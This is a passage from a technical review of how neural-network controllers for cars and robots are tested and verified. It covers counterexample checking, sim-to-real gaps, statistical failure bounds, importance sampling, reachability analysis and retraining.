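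The method also worked when the researchers rounded the network's commands to a few fixed levels, which makes the slope of the network's output infinite at each jump. When they learned the plant model from 100 short simulations instead of using the true model, the certificate was almost as strong. But they estimated the learned model's error statistically, so that certificate holds only if the estimate is right. The method requires a plant that is close to linear and a controller with limited memory.

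These experiments perturbed one measured angle, whereas Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, consider changes to camera images from which a network estimates how well the tyres grip the road. They run the network on many noisy copies of each image and calculate an interval that covers its median estimate for any image change up to a chosen size. They widen the interval to allow for the network's ordinary error, then give it to a controller that can keep the car in its lane at every level of grip inside it. Allowing larger image changes widens the interval and makes the car drive more cautiously, until it may have to stop. When the network classifies the weather instead, the certificate can permit harmless errors, such as mistaking a sunny day for a rainy one, which only makes the car more careful.

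### What each approach needs to know about the loop

| Approach | Knowledge of the plant | Knowledge of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification | A simulator that can run with idealised perception | Its answers to chosen images | Counterexamples in the whole loop |
| Scene search | A simulator that produces realistic sensor data | None beyond the simulated runs | Counterexamples and the scenes that cause them |
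| Effort-based metrics | Recorded speeds and distances, and an assumed reaction time | Its detections in labelled recordings | A ranking of errors |
| Invariant-set certification | A linear model with a bound on its error | Its weights, or a proven bound on its output | A proof for all errors up to a given size |

These needs also determine how much work engineers must repeat when part of the system changes, and developers often retrain the network. In compositional falsification, the region of uncertainty remains valid after retraining because both runs that define it use idealised classifiers, so engineers only have to repeat the picture search. A scene search requires new simulations, and an invariant set requires a new certificate for the network.

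If the plant changes, as when a heavier load makes a car brake less well, the region of uncertainty moves, and an invariant set may no longer hold unless the bound on the model's error already covered the change. The effort-based scores stay the same. Stopping for a stationary car that the detector misses at 20 metres still requires braking at 5.6 metres per second squared, even if the loaded car can no longer brake that hard.

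## What a counterexample or a failed search shows

A falsification tool stops when it finds a counterexample or uses up its budget, and both results are easy to over-interpret. Three different claims are at stake:

- Existence: at least one admissible input makes the system violate its specification.
- Likelihood: violations happen often enough in use to matter.
- Absence: no admissible input causes a violation.

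A counterexample proves that a violation exists, but only for the simulator, specification and input range that the tester used. It doesn't show how often the violation would occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates falsification from two other tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Unlike falsification, both tasks require a model of how probable each disturbance is.

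### Checking a counterexample

The easiest check is to run the saved input again, preferably in a different program from the one that found it. In the ARCH competition, this replay exposed false violations from FalCAuN, which samples signals only at fixed times, five seconds apart for the chain of cars. If a gap must reach 15 at some moment and does so only between two samples, FalCAuN reports a violation that never happened. For a requirement that something always hold, the same sampling would miss real violations between samples. According to Khandait and colleagues, FalCAuN can now account for the highest and lowest values between samples, but this prevents the error only when temporal operators are not nested.

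ARIsTEO's throttle inputs were rejected because of a simpler problem, rounding in the result files. The organisers had limited the number of digits to keep the files small, so the export rounded values just below 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which was not allowed. The original inputs were admissible, so the violations may well be real, but nobody could confirm them from the files.

Numerical error matters most when the robustness value is close to zero. By Fainekos and Pappas's theorem, the verdict can't change if the trajectory moves by less than the absolute value of the robustness at every moment. A tester can therefore repeat the run with a smaller time step and check whether the trajectory changes by less than this amount.

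Some simulations also give different results each time they are run. Fremont and colleagues tested the Apollo driving software with a hesitating pedestrian, and ran the same simulation five times for each of four track runs. They measured the difference between two trajectories as the largest deviation in position or timing, in metres and seconds. The repeated simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, and from the track runs by 5.1 to 10.9. The two simulated counterexamples they took to the track had margins of 0.27 and 0.59 metres, too small for the theorem to guarantee that either would recur.

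Both failures recurred on the track, but not in every run. In one scene, the minimum distance in simulation was 2.23 metres, below the 2.5-metre limit, and four track runs gave minimums of 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres. A failure can also occur on the track but not in simulation. Another scene was safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the distance fell to 1.94 metres in its one unsafe track run.

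*SO-101 Bench* (2026) provides a larger comparison, pairing a robot arm's simulated attempts at a task with real ones. The outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the controller. In 57 of the disagreements the robot succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter than its simulated copy and slid away more easily. On these tasks, a simulated success predicted the real outcome less reliably than a simulated failure did.

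A failure that a search finds in simulation may not occur on the real system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that controllers trained in simulation can perform well by exploiting errors in the simulator. A falsification tool could produce violations by exploiting the same errors, because it keeps whichever inputs give the lowest score.

### A simulated failure on a real robot

A disturbance can stay within its allowed range at every moment and still be implausible as a sequence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, where they attacked a neural controller for a four-legged robot. The controller had already performed well in a competition in underground tunnels. They trained a second network to make the robot fall by altering the commanded velocity and the robot's estimate of its own orientation and, in simulation, by also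 pushing on its feet.

The researchers based the limits on experience with real robots. They allowed orientation errors of up to 3 degrees because motion-capture measurements on flat indoor ground had shown errors of almost that size. They did not perturb the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are very accurate. An ordinary learned adversary tended to jump between the extremes of the allowed range, which real estimation errors seldom do, so they penalised abrupt changes and capped the rate of change.

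The researchers then ran the attack on the physical robot, without the pushes. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and with errors of up to 2 degrees it stayed up in both. This is good evidence that the physical robot has the weakness too, and that it isn't just a flaw in the simulator.

Shi and colleagues also conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible", but their experiment doesn't establish how likely the failures are. Within these limits, the attack had to alter at least two of three things together: the commands, the orientation estimate and the forces on the feet. A fall in ordinary use would require a harmful series of commands to coincide with a matching series of estimation errors, and nobody measured how often that happens.

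### When every test passes

Random testing can give a bound on likelihood. Setting $(1-P)^N$, the chance that $N$ independent tests all pass at a failure rate of $P$, to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$P = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,500 passes the bound is 0.2%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a general formula that also covers tests with some failures. To reach a bound of one in a million, a tester needs three million passes, or about 35 days of simulation at one run per second.

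The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. On a simpler controller for the same robot, Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. By the formula, such random pushes cause a fall less than 0.3% of the time. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. It could change the push at every control step, while the random pushes changed at most once every two seconds. The bound is still correct for the random pushes, but it doesn't cover the adversary's sequences.

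A failed adaptive search gives no such bound. Each test depends on the earlier ones, so 1,500 simulations may cover only small variations of one input. Suppose a search settles into the local minimum nearest its random start, and 90% of starts lead to a safe one. A single attempt then misses the violation 90% of the time, whether it runs for 100 simulations or 10,000. Ten independent attempts that all fail support an upper bound of 26% on the tool's success rate per attempt, but this does not bound the system's failure rate.

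The outcome also depends on the search's objective. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for lowering the controller's own reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly but never made it fall. People did little better at making it fall. Each of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

### Part-X and the violating share

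Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, tried to get more out of a failed search. Their method estimates the share of the input box $S$ that violates the requirement,

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x \in S : f(x) \le 0\}}{\mathrm{vol}(S)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the robustness value for input $x$. Part-X divides the box into regions and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation, to the tests in each. If even a cautious estimate of the lowest value in a region is above zero, Part-X classifies the region as satisfying the requirement. If a cautious estimate of the highest value is below zero, it classifies the region as violating. It cuts the remaining regions into smaller pieces and tests them further until it runs out of simulations or the pieces become too small.

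Part-X's guarantees require the robustness value to be smooth within each region and the model to fit the data there. These are strong assumptions for the competition's problems. An input for the chain of cars consists of 40 numbers, but Part-X began with 20 tests per region and had 2,000 in total.

Random sampling provides a check because it finds violations in proportion to their share of the box. The table compares the two for the competition's fixed input format. The last column is the number of successes from random sampling divided by its total simulations, assuming that failed attempts used all 1,500. Where random sampling had no successes, the column gives the 3/N bound for 15,000 tests.

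| Requirement | Part-X successes in ten attempts | Part-X's 95% bounds on the violating share | Share according to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 0 to 0.056% | below 0.02% |
| After a shift into second gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Low engine speed implies speed below 50 | 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | 0.2% |
| All gaps between the cars stay above 7.5 | 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
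| A gap of 8 lasts five seconds in every window | 0 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% |

For the second-gear requirement, Part-X found a violation in every attempt but still gave an upper bound of zero. This is probably because its volume estimate counts only regions classified as violating, so the estimate can stay at zero if the violations are scattered among other regions. Rounding doesn't explain the zero, since the same column contains a bound of 0.0027% for the steam condenser. The bounds can also be too high. If at least 3.4% of inputs broke the engine-speed requirement, random sampling would need at most about 30 simulations on average to find a violation, but it needed 472.

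Part-X never falsified the requirement for a lasting gap of 8, but CRLFal did in eight of ten attempts. Part-X also gave bounds of zero on the volume of violating inputs for a high-throttle fuel-control requirement that two other tools falsified every time. An upper bound of exactly zero is almost certainly wrong in such cases, because if the robustness value is negative at one input and changes continuously around it, all sufficiently close inputs also violate the requirement, and these inputs have a positive volume.

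Free-format results are harder to compare, because another tool's counterexample may be a signal that Part-X's control points can't produce. Part-X gave zero for the condenser in that format, although FReaK had falsified it in every attempt in 2025. Khandait and colleagues published these bounds without analysing them in depth, and they need a separate check before being used as evidence of safety.

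### Volume and probability in use

The share of inputs that cause a violation, even when known exactly, can differ from the probability of a violation in use. The full-throttle inputs that make the car exceed its speed limit fill only a tiny corner of the input box, but a driver joining a motorway may apply very similar inputs. In most of the box, both pedals are pressed at once, which drivers rarely do.

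In the one-number system with a gain of 0.6, only constant inputs above 0.09 broke the requirement, and these make up 5% of the range from −0.1 to 0.1. If small inputs are more common in use, with a probability density that falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at ±0.1, the probability of an input above 0.09 is only 0.5%. Unlike the probability in use, the volume of failing inputs also depends on how many control points the tester chooses.

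### Estimating rare failures

If a tester knows how probable each input is, importance sampling can estimate a small failure probability with far fewer runs than plain sampling. It draws most inputs from the region where failures are common and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let $p$ be the probability density in use and $q$ the density from which the tester draws. The estimate is

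$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}\,\ell(\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th input and $\ell$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, because multiplying by $p/q$ cancels the effect of drawing from $q$.

In the example with a failure probability of 0.5%, 1,000 plain runs give about five violations, and the estimate has a standard error of almost half its value. Suppose the tester instead draws half the runs from $p$ and half evenly from inputs between 0.08 and 0.1. About 250 runs then end in a violation. Their weights average about 0.02, so together they count as about five violations, and the estimate is again 0.5%. Its standard error is about 7% of its value, and plain sampling would need nearly 50 times as many runs to be as precise.

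Drawing some runs from $p$ is a safeguard. If a fraction $\alpha$ of runs comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from $p$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. Failures outside the suspected region still turn up occasionally, and none can distort the estimate with an enormous weight. Dietrich and colleagues use this limit to prove that, with confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure probability is at most

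$$\hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. An adaptive search first locates the suspected region. The tester then fixes $q$ and draws the $N$ counted runs independently, which is why this method gives a guarantee and an adaptive search alone does not.

They tested the method on a car that has to brake behind another. A simple model gave a set of starting speeds and distances that should be safe if the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The simulated car braked at only 3 metres per second squared, and in a reference run of 100 million simulations, 0.845% of starts in the set ended in a collision. The researchers had made all starts in the set equally likely, so in this case that share is also the probability of a collision. The collisions lay in a thin strip along the edge of the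 set. The bound from importance sampling approached the true value faster than the bound from plain sampling.

The gain was smaller for a quadrotor that had to stay within a band of heights. With a million simulations each, importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38% and plain sampling gave 1.43%, while the true value was about 1.37%. The suspected region missed some of the failures, and there is little room to improve on plain sampling when failures are this common. Neither test used a neural controller, but the method needs only simulations, so it would work the same way with one. However, the result is only as good as the distribution $p$, and no such distribution exists for an attacker who chooses the worst input.

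### How reachability analysis differs

Sampling can't prove that there are no violations, because a finite number of runs always leaves some starts untested. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from a range of starts. If that set contains no unsafe states, no run in the model from those starts can violate the requirement. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) verified a neural cruise controller this way. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly brakes. In about five minutes of computation, they proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds from every start in the range.

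The computed set is usually larger than the true one, so a set that touches the unsafe region doesn't prove that a violation exists. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warn that the excess can be severe if a tool for the plant and a tool for the network only exchange their results. In the one-number system with a gain of 0.6, a state between 0.8 and 1.2 moves to between 0.4 and 0.6. A tool that handles plant and controller separately adds a plant term between 0.88 and 1.32 to a command between −0.72 and −0.48, which gives a range from 0.16 to 0.84. This range is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that a large state always comes with a strong correction. After another step the range extends from −0.33 to 0.83, although no run from these starts ever becomes negative. Tools that track how the command depends on the state avoid most of this growth, but they need more computation.

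A completed proof, such as an invariant-set certificate or the minimum-noise guarantee, covers every case within its stated limits. But it applies to a model, so it doesn't show whether the simulator matches the real system or whether the requirement is worded correctly.

### Repairing the controller

Developers often add counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network, as Shi and colleagues did with the simpler controller. Their first adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After retraining the controller against those pushes, they trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. It made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction that the retraining had left out.

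A repair can also create a new weakness to attacks within the original limits. In the one-number system with a gain of 1.6, observation errors of size $\varepsilon$ that alternate in sign push the state past the limit of $2.5\varepsilon$. Lowering the gain to 0.15 fixes that counterexample, since the same errors then never move the state by more than $0.15\varepsilon$. But a constant error of $\varepsilon$, which the old controller tolerated, now pushes the state past the limit after 35 steps, and a test that replays only the old counterexample would miss this failure.

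Shi and colleagues retrained the controller with the adversary active in 5% of the simulated runs, then trained new adversaries against it. These failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the real robot, and the robot followed its commands about as accurately as before. The retraining removed the weakness that the first adversary had exploited, but the second search could have missed others. The researchers note that each run of their method tends to settle on one strategy even if the controller has several weaknesses. Repeating the search with different starting points and objectives would give stronger evidence of robustness.

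Retraining can change the network's output for every input, so earlier passes are not evidence about the new network either. Old tests are useful for catching known faults, but they are no longer an independent sample once developers have used them to train or select the new network. A tester can claim the 0.2% bound for the repaired controller only if it passes all of 1,500 newly drawn random tests.
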